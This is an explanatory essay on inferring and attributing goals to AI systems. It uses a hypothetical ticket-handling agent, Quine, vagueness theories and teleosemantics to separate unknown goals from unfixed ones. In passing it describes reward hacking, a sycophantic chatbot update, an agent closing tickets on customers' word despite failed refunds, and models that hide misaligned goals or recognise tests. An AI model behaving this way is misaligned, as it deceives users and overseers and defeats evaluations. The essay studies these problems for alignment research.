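# Unknown and indeterminate AI goals, and supervaluation as a test of alignment

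## What is an AI system's goal?

An AI system's goal is the outcome that its actions aim at, such as a won game for a chess program or working software for a coding agent. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, care about goals mainly because knowing a system's goal helps predict how it will act in untested situations. When engineers write a program by hand, they can often point to the line that states its goal. Modern systems learn their behaviour from data and contain no such line, so researchers have to infer the goal from what the system does and what they can find out about its inner workings. That evidence often fits several goals equally well.

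An AI system may have one of several candidate goals without anyone knowing which. Or there may be nothing about the system that makes one of them right and the rest wrong. Either way, the sentence "this model is aligned" is hard to assess. One option is supervaluation, a technique from philosophical logic, which counts the sentence as true only if it holds for every goal that the facts leave open.

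### Reward, intention and attribution

People use the word "goal" for three things that can differ: the reward in a system's training, what its developers intended, and whatever best explains the finished system's behaviour.

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text one token (roughly, one word) at a time. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes how developers train them. First, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens in large amounts of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the predictions more accurate. Then people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of responses that scored well. In reinforcement learning, a common method for this later phase, the rating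 is a number called the reward.

An AI system's goal is not necessarily the reward used to train it. Training changes the system's weights in ways that push its behaviour toward whatever earns more reward, but the finished system need not represent reward at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a system rewarded for grabbing trash. Training strengthens the circuit that triggers a grab when trash comes into view, and that circuit can work without representing reward. Some people expect powerful systems to seek reward for its own sake. The essay treats this as one possibility among several, because other motivations would lead a system to earn just as much reward.

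The intended goal is the goal the developers meant the system to have. It tends to differ from the reward because developers can only reward what they can measure. For example, the coding agent in the same essay is rewarded for the number of test cases it passes, plus a score from a reward model (a second model that stands in for a human judge). The developers want good code, but if some of the test cases contain mistakes, an agent that cared only about good code would earn less reward than one that cared about passing tests, because passing the mistaken tests is rewarded too.

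That leaves the goal that an observer assigns to the finished system. A goal attribution is a hypothesis that explains what a system does by assigning it a goal, usually together with beliefs and abilities. For example, someone who says that a chatbot is "trying to be helpful" is making a goal attribution.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows all three senses. The new version flattered its users, validated their doubts and reinforced their negative emotions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, cites OpenAI's explanation, which attributed the behaviour to how the company had weighted its reward signals, including user feedback. Nobody had asked for flattery, so it was not part of the intended goal. OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user", which is a goal attribution. It is a reasonable one, but a model that aimed at good ratings, and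 had learned that pleased users give them, would have behaved in much the same way.

### Goals without minds

People explain one another's behaviour using what philosophers call propositional attitudes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes these as attitudes, such as belief and desire, toward a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside are different attitudes toward the same proposition, and they lead people to do different things.

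Chalmers thinks that anyone worried about AI safety needs to know both which proposition a system represents and what attitude the system takes toward it. Researchers who find only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active inside a system cannot tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If they know it represents the proposition that an earthquake has occurred, they still need to know whether the system believes this or is trying to make it true. AI researchers usually use less loaded words for these two attitudes, calling a system's beliefs its "model" of the world and its desires its "goals".

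Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. (A disposition is what a person or system would do in a given situation, whether or not the situation ever arises.) An observer who sees only actions therefore has to infer beliefs and desires together. Somebody who walks past a café may not want coffee, or may want it but believe that the café is closed.

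*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are decent guesses at an animal's motives in most situations, so an observer can hold the motive fixed and work out the belief. This is harder with language models, because their motives are as uncertain as their beliefs. One obvious candidate is reducing training loss (the error that training minimises), but according to the paper, this is probably too abstract to be a psychological goal.

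Chalmers proposes attributing "generalized propositional attitudes" to AI systems. These are states that explain some of what beliefs and desires explain, but don't require a mind. The proposal avoids an objection many people would raise, that a language model can't have desires because it has no mind. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without crediting it with an inner life. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a later work by Chalmers, uses the term "quasi-desires" in the same spirit. A system quasi-desires something if it counts as desiring it under an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour. This leaves open whether the system really desires it.

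This sense of "goal" may be so thin that almost anything qualifies. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, discusses ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet it seems to Congdon to differ from a language model in quality and not just in degree. Congdon may well be right about minds, but the worry matters less for alignment. A system that reliably steers toward a bad outcome is dangerous whether or not it has a mind, and the thin sense is enough to describe the steering.

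A system does not automatically have thin goals either. According to interpretationism, to have a goal is to behave in a way that is best explained by attributing that goal, and behaviour can be too disorganised to explain this way. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models meet this standard. They think the models' behaviour in game environments suggests real plans but is not decisive evidence of them. They also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how concepts like desire apply to them.

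### What "aligned" ordinarily claims

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of alignment: the process of ensuring that an AI's goals, values and behaviours are consistent with what its creators or operators intended. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so much current research uses a reduced definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

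Under the common definition, a particular model is aligned if the goal it has is the goal its developers intended. Some other readings of "aligned" concern only behaviour, but developers mostly want to know about behaviour they have not seen yet, and the goal still matters for predicting that. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on AI motivations, illustrates this with reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A system might do this because it seeks reward, because it seeks apparent success, or because training left it with a collection of narrow habits. Its behaviour could be identical in training in each case but very different after release. A competent reward-seeker has reason to find creative new ways of getting reward as they become available, while narrow habits are unlikely to carry over to such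 unprecedented methods.

### The ticket agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model with access to tools, to handle customer support. Each request arrives as a ticket. The agent reads it, looks up the customer's account, issues refunds or changes settings where needed, writes to the customer, and closes the ticket. A customer whose problem persists can reopen it. The company wants problems solved but can't measure that directly, so in training it rewarded two things it could log: whether the customer said the problem was solved, and whether the ticket stayed closed.

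The agent has now handled 10,000 tickets. Three attributions fit everything it has done:

- **A1:** it aims for the customer's problem to be solved. This is the intended goal.
- **A2:** it aims for the customer to *say* that the problem is solved.
- **A3:** it aims for the ticket to stay closed for 30 days.

Which of these was correct made no practical difference on those 10,000 tickets. Customers could tell whether their problem was gone, said so honestly, and quickly reopened the ticket if it was not. Fixing the problem was therefore the surest way to achieve any of the three outcomes, and the agent fixed it. Another 10,000 tickets of the same kind would not show which is correct, since each would fit A1, A2 and A3 equally well. The answer still matters to the company, because the agent is aligned in the ordinary sense if A1 is correct but not if A2 or A3 is, even though it has so far done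 everything the company wanted.

To tell the attributions apart, the company needs a split case, which is a situation where two goal attributions recommend different actions. Suppose a customer complains of a double charge. The agent issues a refund, and the customer reads the confirmation email and replies that the problem is solved. But the payment log shows that the refund failed. A1 recommends sending the refund again. A2 recommends closing the ticket, because the customer has already said that the problem is solved. A3 recommends sending the refund again if the customer will see on next week's bank statement that the money is missing and reopen the ticket, but closing the ticket if the customer never reads bank statements.

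A1 and A3 differ on another ticket, in which a customer's router keeps dropping its connection. The agent can apply a patch that will hold for about six weeks or arrange a permanent repair, which requires the customer to reopen the ticket in a few days to confirm a time. The repair is better under A1, and the patch is better under A3. Under A2, the two are equally good if the customer would call the problem solved after either.

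Split cases are the natural way to test a goal attribution, but their results also depend on what the agent believes. Suppose the agent closes the refund ticket. This favours A2 only if the agent had read and understood the payment log. Otherwise, A1 plus a false belief explains the closure just as well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They raise the related problem that consistent failure may show that a system lacks an ability rather than the goal. They also warn that a system with the wrong goal could act as its developers want whenever doing so serves that goal.

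Arghal and colleagues' own experiments include what amounts to a split case. They had a language model navigate small grids to a target square, one move at a time, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. A system that aimed only at reaching the target by the shortest route would never go out of its way for the key, while a system that also aimed at collecting keys would. The model reached the target in 98.9% of runs and picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Neither description fits these results well, because the model left the key behind in 83% of runs, yet most of its wasted moves were toward it. Arghal and colleagues describe the key as a distractor, which is sensible, but this also attributes a goal to the model, since it treats reaching the target as the goal and going for the key as a lapse.

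The company could stage the refund ticket, the router ticket and many more, and its engineers could also study the agent's weights. Suppose they have done some of this and A1, A2 and A3 all still fit. They might conclude that the agent has an *unknown goal*, meaning that some fact they have not found determines which of the three it has. That fact might be how the agent would act on a ticket that nobody has staged. They might instead conclude that the agent has an *unfixed goal*, meaning that more than one attribution would be equally correct even if they knew everything about the agent.

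## How does an unknown goal differ from one that nothing fixes?

We could tell whether the ticket agent's goal was unknown or unfixed only if we had all the facts about its weights, training history, dispositions and the setting it works in. One goal attribution would then fit better than all the others if the goal was merely unknown, but several would still tie for the best fit if it was unfixed.

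A system's goal can be partly unknown and partly indeterminate. Suppose the full facts rule out A3 (the ticket stays closed for 30 days), though nobody has checked, but fit A1 (the problem is solved) and A2 (the customer says it is solved) equally well. More testing would then let the company rule out A3 but would never help it choose between A1 and A2. The company might also not know whether it is facing an unknown goal or an indeterminate one, and this is probably the usual situation for anyone who studies a real model.

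### Two versions of the ticket agent

Two hypothetical agents have the same record of 10,000 good tickets. There are 100 split cases between A1 and A2 in which, as with the failed refund, the customer has said the problem is solved but the payment log shows it is not. Nobody has staged any of these cases. To rule out false beliefs, we assume that both agents would read and understand the log every time.

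Version one would close the ticket in all 100 cases. Nobody knows this, but it is a fact about the agent, in the way that it is a fact about a wine glass in a cupboard that it would break if someone dropped it. The company could discover it by staging a handful of the tickets. A1 is wrong about version one, and A2 fits it. (These cases only decide between A1 and A2. Some further rival, such as an aim to finish each ticket in as few steps as possible, would need split cases of its own.)

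Version two would close 48 of the tickets and keep working on 52. The closures do not cluster by the size of the refund, the customer's tone or anything else, and no shared internal state separates the two groups. A network with fixed settings always gives the same output for the same input, so something in the computation must differ between a ticket it closes and a ticket it keeps open. The example assumes that these differences have nothing in common. One ticket's outcome depends on how the customer spells a street name, another's on a stray line break, and someone who knew all 100 explanations could not use them to predict a 101st case.

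The slight lean toward A1 means little, since a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads between 48 and 52 times in about 38% of trials.

### Could version two have a mixed goal?

Version two might instead have a definite goal that mixes A1 and A2. People often have mixed goals. A doctor, for example, may want patients both to recover and to be pleased. But a mixed goal is one more goal attribution, and it has to explain the agent's behaviour better than the other attributions do.

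Suppose the mixture means that the agent cares somewhat about solving the problem and somewhat about what the customer says. It should then close the ticket when the missing refund is small, such as $3, and keep working when it is large, such as $3,000. In version two, the closures follow no pattern, so they don't depend on the amount.

An either-or goal explains the split better. Perhaps the agent wants the problem to be solved *or* the customer to say it is. Closing and continuing would then be equally good on every split ticket, so an arbitrary 48–52 division is roughly what one would expect. The company could test this by making closure slightly better under both A1 and A2, for example by arranging for the next customer to get an answer an hour sooner if the agent closes the ticket now. A truly indifferent agent would then close all 100 tickets. If that happened, the reply would be right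 that the agent has a fixed goal, though one broader than A1 or A2 and still not the one the company intended.

If the division stayed near 48–52 and still had no pattern, indifference would not explain it. Decision theorists apply the same test to people. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose after one of the salaries rises by $100, which suggests that they never ranked the careers as exactly equal. If version two is like this, and small bonuses don't tip it either way, its mixed goal amounts to the statement that the agent closes these 48 tickets and works on those 52. That statement is true, but it lists the agent's actions without explaining them, and a random number generator has a "goal" in that sense too.

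### Quine on physics and translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew a similar contrast in the mid-twentieth century. Two theories in physics may fit every possible observation and yet contradict each other, which is called the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Quine generally held, though he wavered later, that there is still a fact about which theory is true. On this view, the hidden particles that a theory describes either exist or don't, even if no one can tell.

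Translation is different, in Quine's view. A linguist among speakers of an unknown language hears them say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", or it might mean "undetached part of a rabbit". Either choice fits everything the speakers would say in any situation, provided the linguist adjusts the translation of other phrases to match, so that what seemed to mean "is the same as" now means "belongs to the same animal as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the general thesis, known as the indeterminacy of translation, that every language has indefinitely many rival translation manuals, all equally adequate. Quine held that two manuals can conflict even when all the physical facts are settled, and that no further fact then makes one of them correct, so the linguist has not merely failed to find the right one.

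Claims about AI systems can be of either kind. "The network contains a component that checks the payment log" is a hypothesis about a physical object, and engineers who haven't looked are in the position of Quine's physicists. "Its goal is A1 rather than A2" is more like a translation if people still disagree about it after agreeing on every weight and disposition. That disagreement would remain for version two, but not for version one, whose dispositions already favour A2.

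Critics of Quine reply that his argument relies too heavily on what speakers are disposed to say, and that facts about their brains might favour one translation manual over another. The same reply can be made about AI, since researchers can inspect a system's weights. How strong the reply is depends on what it is to have a goal. Inner workings will matter less to interpretationists than to people who think of a goal as something stored inside the system.

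The encyclopedia's entry cites a warning by Israel Scheffler, a colleague of Quine's, that people who declare a question indeterminate stop looking for the answer. Many physicists stopped asking whether cold is the absence of heat or heat the absence of cold after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question, even though it has an answer. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" also sounds unanswerable until someone points out that the rib cage ends somewhere. A researcher with a few hundred muddled test results should suspect that they have missed a distinction before concluding that nothing fixes the system's goal.

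### Evidence, words and the world

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, distinguish three sources of conflict over whether a sentence is true: epistemic (our evidence), semantic (our words) and ontic (the world). Version one is plainly epistemic, but version two is harder to classify.

*Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* gives the example of an invented word, "nice", with rules for numbers below 13 and above 15 but none for those in between. Whether 14 is "nice" is unsettled because the word's inventor never finished the definition, and more information about 14 wouldn't settle it. The word "goal" is probably like this. Ordinary usage makes it clear enough what to say about an agent that goes the same way in 100 split cases out of 100, but no one has decided how uneven an agent's choices must be for one outcome to count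 as its goal. If engineers defined a system's goal as the outcome it serves in more than half of the split cases, version two's goal would be A1. If they required 90%, its goal would be neither A1 nor A2. Both rules are consistent with what people have meant by "goal" so far.

Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, defend the possibility that the world itself is a source of indeterminacy. On their account, a question is metaphysically indeterminate if it is indefinite and the source of the indefiniteness is the "non-representational world", meaning the world apart from our language and thought. As a rough test, they suggest imagining that all the relevant language were perfectly precise and asking whether anything besides ignorance would still keep the question open.

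Barnes and Williams use the example of Fred, a foetus at an intermediate stage of development. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Fred has the mental capacities that would make him a person. On their view, he either is a person or isn't, but reality leaves it unsettled which. He does not belong to a third category between persons and non-persons. They treat this unsettledness as basic and don't try to explain it in other terms. They also keep bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, so an unsettled statement is still one or the other.

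By their test, the problem in version two seems to be about words. Once the engineers have picked a precise rule for "goal", the numbers 48 and 52 determine the answer, and nothing about the agent remains unsettled. Worldly indeterminacy would require a more unusual case. Language models usually choose each token by a random draw, so what an agent would have done on a ticket that nobody staged may depend on a draw that never took place. If nothing settles how that draw would have come out, then nothing settles whether the agent would have closed the ticket, no matter how precise our words are. Even then, the *probability* of closure could be definite. Also, in practice, computers make these draws with an algorithm whose starting number determines the result. So worldly indeterminacy about an AI system's goal is possible but, on present evidence, an unlikely explanation.

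The philosopher Jessica Wilson proposed a different account of worldly indeterminacy in a 2013 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry *Determinables and Determinates*. A determinable is a general property, such as being red, and its determinates are more specific ways of having it, such as being scarlet. On Wilson's account, a state of affairs is indeterminate when something in it has a determinable property but, at some level of detail, no unique determinate of that property. Mount Everest, for example, has a boundary but no unique precise boundary, because many overlapping masses of rock are equally good candidates for being the mountain. In other cases there are too few candidates. For example, there may be grounds today for saying that tomorrow's sea battle will have an outcome, but none for any particular outcome.

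This account keeps what is right in the reply about mixed goals. Version two definitely aims at resolved tickets, in a loose sense of "resolved". A1 and A2 are more specific forms of that aim, and neither is uniquely the agent's. The loose aim isn't specific enough to answer the company's question.

Wilson (2014), in *Are There Indeterminate States of Affairs?*, contrasts her account with those like Barnes and Williams's. They hold that every candidate state of affairs is precise and that it is unsettled which one obtains. On Wilson's view, it is true that an imprecise state obtains. If the company asks whether A1 is the agent's one specific goal, Barnes and Williams could answer that this is unsettled, while Wilson could answer no. Some philosophers prefer Wilson's account because a theorem in quantum mechanics rules out giving every property of a quantum system a precise value at once,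 which leaves Barnes and Williams without precise candidates. That objection has little force for the ticket agent, since A1 and A2 are each coherent on their own.

"Unfixed" covers indeterminacy whether it comes from words or from the world, because more facts about the agent would not resolve it. When it comes from words, the company can also define "goal" more strictly, but this has limited use. Under the more-than-half rule, version two has the intended goal, yet the customer still doesn't get the refund in 48 of the 100 cases.

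### Would someone who knew everything know the goal?

One way to tell an unknown goal from an unfixed one is to imagine someone who knows all the relevant facts. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) compares two questions that most people hesitate to answer. We don't know whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but somebody better informed could tell us. We also hesitate to say whether a glass two-thirds full is "pretty full", but someone who knew all the relevant facts would hesitate too.

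Chalmers uses a similar idea in his thesis that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a limited description of the world. He makes an exception for indeterminate claims. In *Scrying an Indeterminate World*, Turner (2014) suggests that this is because there is nothing to know if a claim is indeterminate, so the reasoner has not failed by not knowing it.

If such a person had every physical fact about the ticket agent, they would immediately answer A2 for version one. For version two, they would report the 48 closures and the 52 continuations and decline to name a goal. But a goal may be fixed even when the ideally informed person can't name it.

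Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, epistemicism, blocks this conclusion. It holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. An exact number of dollars makes a person rich, and one dollar less would not be enough. *The omniscient speaker puzzle* (Domosławski 2024) explains why the boundary would stay hidden. What a word applies to depends on how a whole community uses it, in ways too complicated for anyone to follow, and small changes in usage would move the boundary. Suppose Dan has $40,000 and that this is just enough to be rich. If people had used "rich" a little differently, "Dan is rich" would have been false, but we would still have said it. We would be right only by luck, and Williamson holds that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.

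The same could be true of "goal". Perhaps our usage puts the boundary at 52 split cases out of 100, so that A1 is correct about version two, but slightly different usage would have put it at 53. Someone who knew everything about the agent could then believe truly that its goal is A1 and still not know it, because they don't know exactly where the word "goal" applies. They would decline to say what version two's goal is whether there was a hidden fact about it or no fact at all.

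It might help to give this person all the facts about language as well, since speech is part of the physical world. Domosławski discusses a puzzle of Adam Sennet's about a speaker called Barney, who knows the cut-off for "rich" because he knows every use of the word and exactly how usage determines what it applies to. If Williamson is right, an equally well-informed expert on "goal" could say what version two's goal is, but otherwise there may be no cut-off to know. So the test can't settle the dispute about vagueness, because we would need to settle it before we could say what the expert would answer.

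Attempts to imagine the experiment support this, because each philosopher's theory of vagueness seems to determine their prediction. In *God's silence*, Paganini (2010) considers a row of women whose heights fall in tiny steps from two metres to one, and an omniscient being who must say whether each is tall. Williamson argued that all such beings, if they were cooperative and equally cautious, would stop saying "yes" at the same woman. John Hawthorne replied that the "yes" would fade out gradually. Paganini argues that if vagueness lies in the rules of language, an omniscient being could not cooperate in the exercise.

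Bivalence raises a different problem. If Barnes and Williams are right that unsettled statements are still true or false, someone who learned that it was unsettled whether A1 was correct could still wonder whether it *was* correct. Turner notes that Chalmers's exception seems reasonable only if a claim can't be both true and indeterminate.

Epistemicists do not have to say that version two secretly has A1 or A2. In his teaching notes *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Dorr (2005) reports Williamson's view that when our use of a word favours neither applying it nor withholding it, a statement that applies it is false by default. If nothing in our use of "goal" favours crediting version two with A1, then it is false that A1 is its goal, and the same goes for A2. Dorr wonders whether this default can break every tie, since a name such as "Kilimanjaro" might be related in exactly the same way to two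 candidates and still refer to just one.

So the ideal-information test can't show that a goal is unfixed. It is still useful for deciding when to stop testing, because Williamson and his opponents agree that further facts about the agent would reveal version one's goal but leave version two's unresolved.

### Agents that only look unfixed

The same headline result, 48 closures and 52 continuations, could come from agents with very different problems.

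An agent with an unfixed goal is different from an agent with no goal. When a goal is unfixed, several goal attributions explain the agent's behaviour well, and equally so. If version two handled ordinary tickets as erratically as it handles split cases, issuing refunds that no one had asked for and abandoning repairs halfway, no attribution would explain its behaviour well, and it would have no goal. But version two handles everyday tickets competently. If the usual refund tool were down, it would look for another way to pay the customer, which A1 and A2 both predict and "it has no goal" does not. The border between the two conditions is vague, since nobody has said how well an attribution has to explain an agent's behaviour to count.

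Goals can also depend on context. Language models take on different characters according to their instructions, and the company may have deployed its agent under two sets of instructions. Suppose all 48 closures would occur where the instructions describe a brisk assistant who values the customer's time, and all 52 continuations where they describe a careful case-worker. We could then use the instructions to predict the 101st case with confidence. The agent has A2 in one role and A1 in the other. There may still be no good answer to what *the* goal of the underlying model is, but its goal in each role is fixed, and the company could stop using the brisk role.

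The goal may instead have changed. If the agent would have closed all 48 tickets dated before a retraining in June and would work on all 52 dated after it, it had one fixed goal in May and has another in July. Wilson's definition allows for this because it concerns whether a thing has a unique determinate *at a given time*. A goal attribution should include a date for the same reason, at least when the developers keep updating the system.

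A date can also be part of the goal. An agent might aim all along to solve problems until the end of the year and to collect only thank-you messages after that. Until then, its record would look the same as that of an agent with A1.

### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

Goals of this kind are central to an argument that no one can reliably align a language model. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American article, Arvan (2025) argues that a model could meet a practically infinite number of situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny fraction of them. Whatever they observe will fit infinitely many misaligned functions as well as it fits the aligned one, so safety tests can never reliably show that a model is aligned. The article compares "tell humans the truth" with a function on which the model tells the truth until it gains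 power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. All the data from before that moment fit both. (The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.) Arvan extends the point to research on models' inner workings, because those findings also come from limited conditions, and says that a paper in the journal *AI & Society* proves it.

Arvan's premises support the claim that a model's goal is unknown, but not the claim that it is unfixed. Always telling the truth and telling the truth only until a certain moment are different dispositions, and a model that has one lacks the other. This is the same situation as version one of the ticket agent, but with a much worse outcome. Arvan's warnings even depend on the goal being fixed, because a model can hide a misaligned goal until it is too late only if it has one.

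Arvan also appeals to a puzzle about rule-following that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke's sceptic says that nothing about a person's past makes it true that they meant addition by "plus", rather than some odd rule that gives different answers for numbers they have never added. But a network with fixed weights and settings computes one particular function, or one particular set of probabilities, for every input it can take, including inputs nobody has tried. It can still be unclear which *goal* that function expresses, as it is with version two, but counting the functions that fit a finite set of tests does not show this or support the stronger claim.

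A model that reads a limited number of tokens from a limited vocabulary can receive only finitely many prompts, so Arvan's claim that users could give it an "uncountably large number" can't be literally right. But this part of the argument doesn't need an infinite number, because nobody will ever test more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts that are only 20 tokens long.

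The bigger problem is that the same reasoning would imply that bridge inspections and drug trials are worthless. The results of a bridge inspection can fit both the hypothesis that the bridge is sound and the hypothesis that it will be sound only until next week. Nelson Goodman made this point about all inductive reasoning in the 1950s, and people did not conclude that inspections were pointless. Two hypotheses can fit the same data without being equally likely. To show that safety tests are worthless, Arvan would have to show that the misaligned functions are likely enough to worry about, and their number doesn't establish that.

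Arvan's remedy has the same problem. Arvan proposes managing AI systems the way societies manage people, with police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it is consistent with the hypothesis that deterrence works only until it matters most. Similarly, every trustworthy person's record is consistent with the hypothesis that they will be honest only until they gain power. If finite evidence can support reliance on the police, it can also support some reliance on tests.

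Arvan could answer that a bridge does not behave differently when an inspector is watching. The article points out that language models can recognise tests and give the responses they expect the testers to want, and that no model has yet had real power over humanity, so no test has covered that condition. This is a much better reason for worry than the number of possible functions. Testers can put a false date in a prompt to check for behaviour that depends on the date, but convincing a capable model that it controls a country's power stations is far harder. How serious the problem is depends on how well a given model can spot a test and on what its training was likely to produce, and researchers can gather evidence about both. That evidence would not help with version two, because the company could learn what the agent would do in all 100 split cases and still have no grounds for choosing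 between A1 and A2.

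## Do the facts about a trained network fix its goal?

Version one of the ticket agent would close all 100 split tickets, and under most theories of what a goal is, its goal would be A2 (the customer says the problem is solved). Version two would close 48 and keep working on 52, and the theories differ about its goal because they base goals on different facts. Some philosophers look for a state inside the network that functions as a goal, or ask what training selected the network to do. Interpretationists ask which goal attribution best explains what the network does and would do. Others think one state can have several contents at once, and some researchers deny that language models have goals at all.

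### Looking for the goal inside the network

Representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that wanting something means having an internal state that represents it and steers behaviour towards it. If they are right, version two's choices on split tickets are evidence about its goal but don't determine it, just as someone who wants to lose weight may still accept cake half the time.

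The example assumed that no shared internal state separates the tickets version two closes from the ones it keeps open, but a single state could still be active on all 100. Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity that represents the customer's problem as solved and, on ordinary tickets, keeps the agent working until the problem is solved. On 48 of the split tickets, a stray line break or an oddly spelled street name interferes with the pattern. For a representationalist, version two's goal is then A1 (the problem is solved), and the 48 closures are slips. If the pattern represents the customer's *statement* instead, the goal is A2 and the 52 continuations are slips. A network with both patterns has a mixed goal, and a network with neither has no goal. So a representationalist can't classify version two until someone has looked inside it.

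Researchers have answered simpler questions by examining a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program that takes only the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. To test whether the model itself used the information the probe picked up, the researchers altered the activity that encoded particular squares, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board.

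Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They expect the question of desires to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a network's internals.

Goals are harder to find in a network than the states of Othello squares. One widely used method locates where a network stores a "fact", such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, by corrupting the network's activity and seeing which repairs restore the right answer. Chalmers points out that this method is meant for beliefs and does not, as it stands, apply to goals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are also too coarse to distinguish one attitude from another. A state that seems to be a belief might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is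 treating something as good enough to act on without believing it. We can tell the two apart in people by changing the evidence and the practical stakes and watching what they do, since acceptance varies with the stakes and belief shouldn't.

The same difficulty arises with the ticket agent. A state that represents "the problem is solved" could be its goal, a prediction, or a running check on progress. Friedman and Duede mention a list of typical marks of desire, including acting to bring about the desired outcome, attending to reasons for it, and noticing information that bears on it. Checking for most of these means watching the system in many settings, so even perfect access to the network might not be enough to identify its goal.

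The most serious problem for a representationalist would be a system that acts competently without any goal state. There are hints of this in the Othello model, where Lin and colleagues found evidence that many moves come from narrow rules working alongside the model of the board. If version two turned out to handle tickets with thousands of such rules and no state that stands for either A1 or A2, a representationalist would have to call it goalless, even though it looks for another way to pay the customer when the refund tool is down. It would be more reasonable to conclude that a system can have a goal without storing it anywhere in particular.

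### What training selected for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why natural selection preserved them. In the same way, a state represents whatever explains why natural selection preserved it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can stand in for natural selection, since it tends to keep settings of the weights that reduce the network's error and change the others. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the weights toward lower error. Under either process, there is a clear sense in which a system can do what it was selected for, or fail to.

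The standard example in the literature, a frog catching flies, shows why it would be difficult for the company to read the agent's goal off its training records. When a small dark object crosses the frog's field of vision, a state in its nervous system makes it shoot out its tongue. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) describes a long dispute about what this state represents. Karen Neander's answer is a small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog can detect. Ruth Millikan's theory favours something more like frog food, because catching the object helped the frog's ancestors only when they could eat it. The full explanation of why the state survived includes both the object's being small, dark and moving and its being food.

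Bergman sets desires aside, but the ticket agent's goal raises a similar problem. When the agent fixed a refund in training, the customer's problem went away, and the customer said it was solved. The log then recorded a success, and the algorithm strengthened the weights responsible. Each step caused the next, and each helps to explain why the agent's habits survived. A simple form of teleosemantics that counts every step therefore leaves version two's goal undetermined between A1 and A2.

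A theory could instead favour the link closest to the reward, which would make A2 a better answer than A1. But the log entry is closer to the reward than A2 is, and the change in the weights is closer still. Neander raised this objection to Millikan's theory using male hoverflies, which chase females. Only fertile females whose eggs hatched contributed to later generations, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that a male makes a mistake whenever he chases an infertile one. Neander's own theory tends to have the opposite problem, implying that the frog represents the pattern of light on its retina.

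Teleosemantics also has trouble telling the two versions of the agent apart. Suppose both went through the same training and turned out differently only because their initial random weights differed. A theory that looked only at what earned reward would give them the same goal, although one closes every split ticket and the other closes about half. A teleosemanticist could plausibly reply that training selected different components in the two networks, but then the engineers would have to examine the networks' internals again. If they traced the history of every component and found no relevant difference, yet the agents still reliably pursued different outcomes, that would be strong evidence that history doesn't fix goals.

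### Chalmers's complete theory

Chalmers hopes for a theory that draws on all of this. If we had a complete account of what gives states their content, and knew everything about an AI system's algorithm and the relevant parts of its environment, we should be able to work out what it believes and wants. A program could then keep a "thought log". For a chess system, the log might list the goal of winning the game, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win it, and the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects this to take decades and accepts that a complete theory may be impossible.

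Most existing theories of representation rely on two ideas: that a state represents what it correlates with (information), and that it represents what it leads the system to act on or bring about (use). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy. Use works better for those, but Chalmers concedes that use theories "often leave many indeterminacies", so theorists increasingly combine the two.

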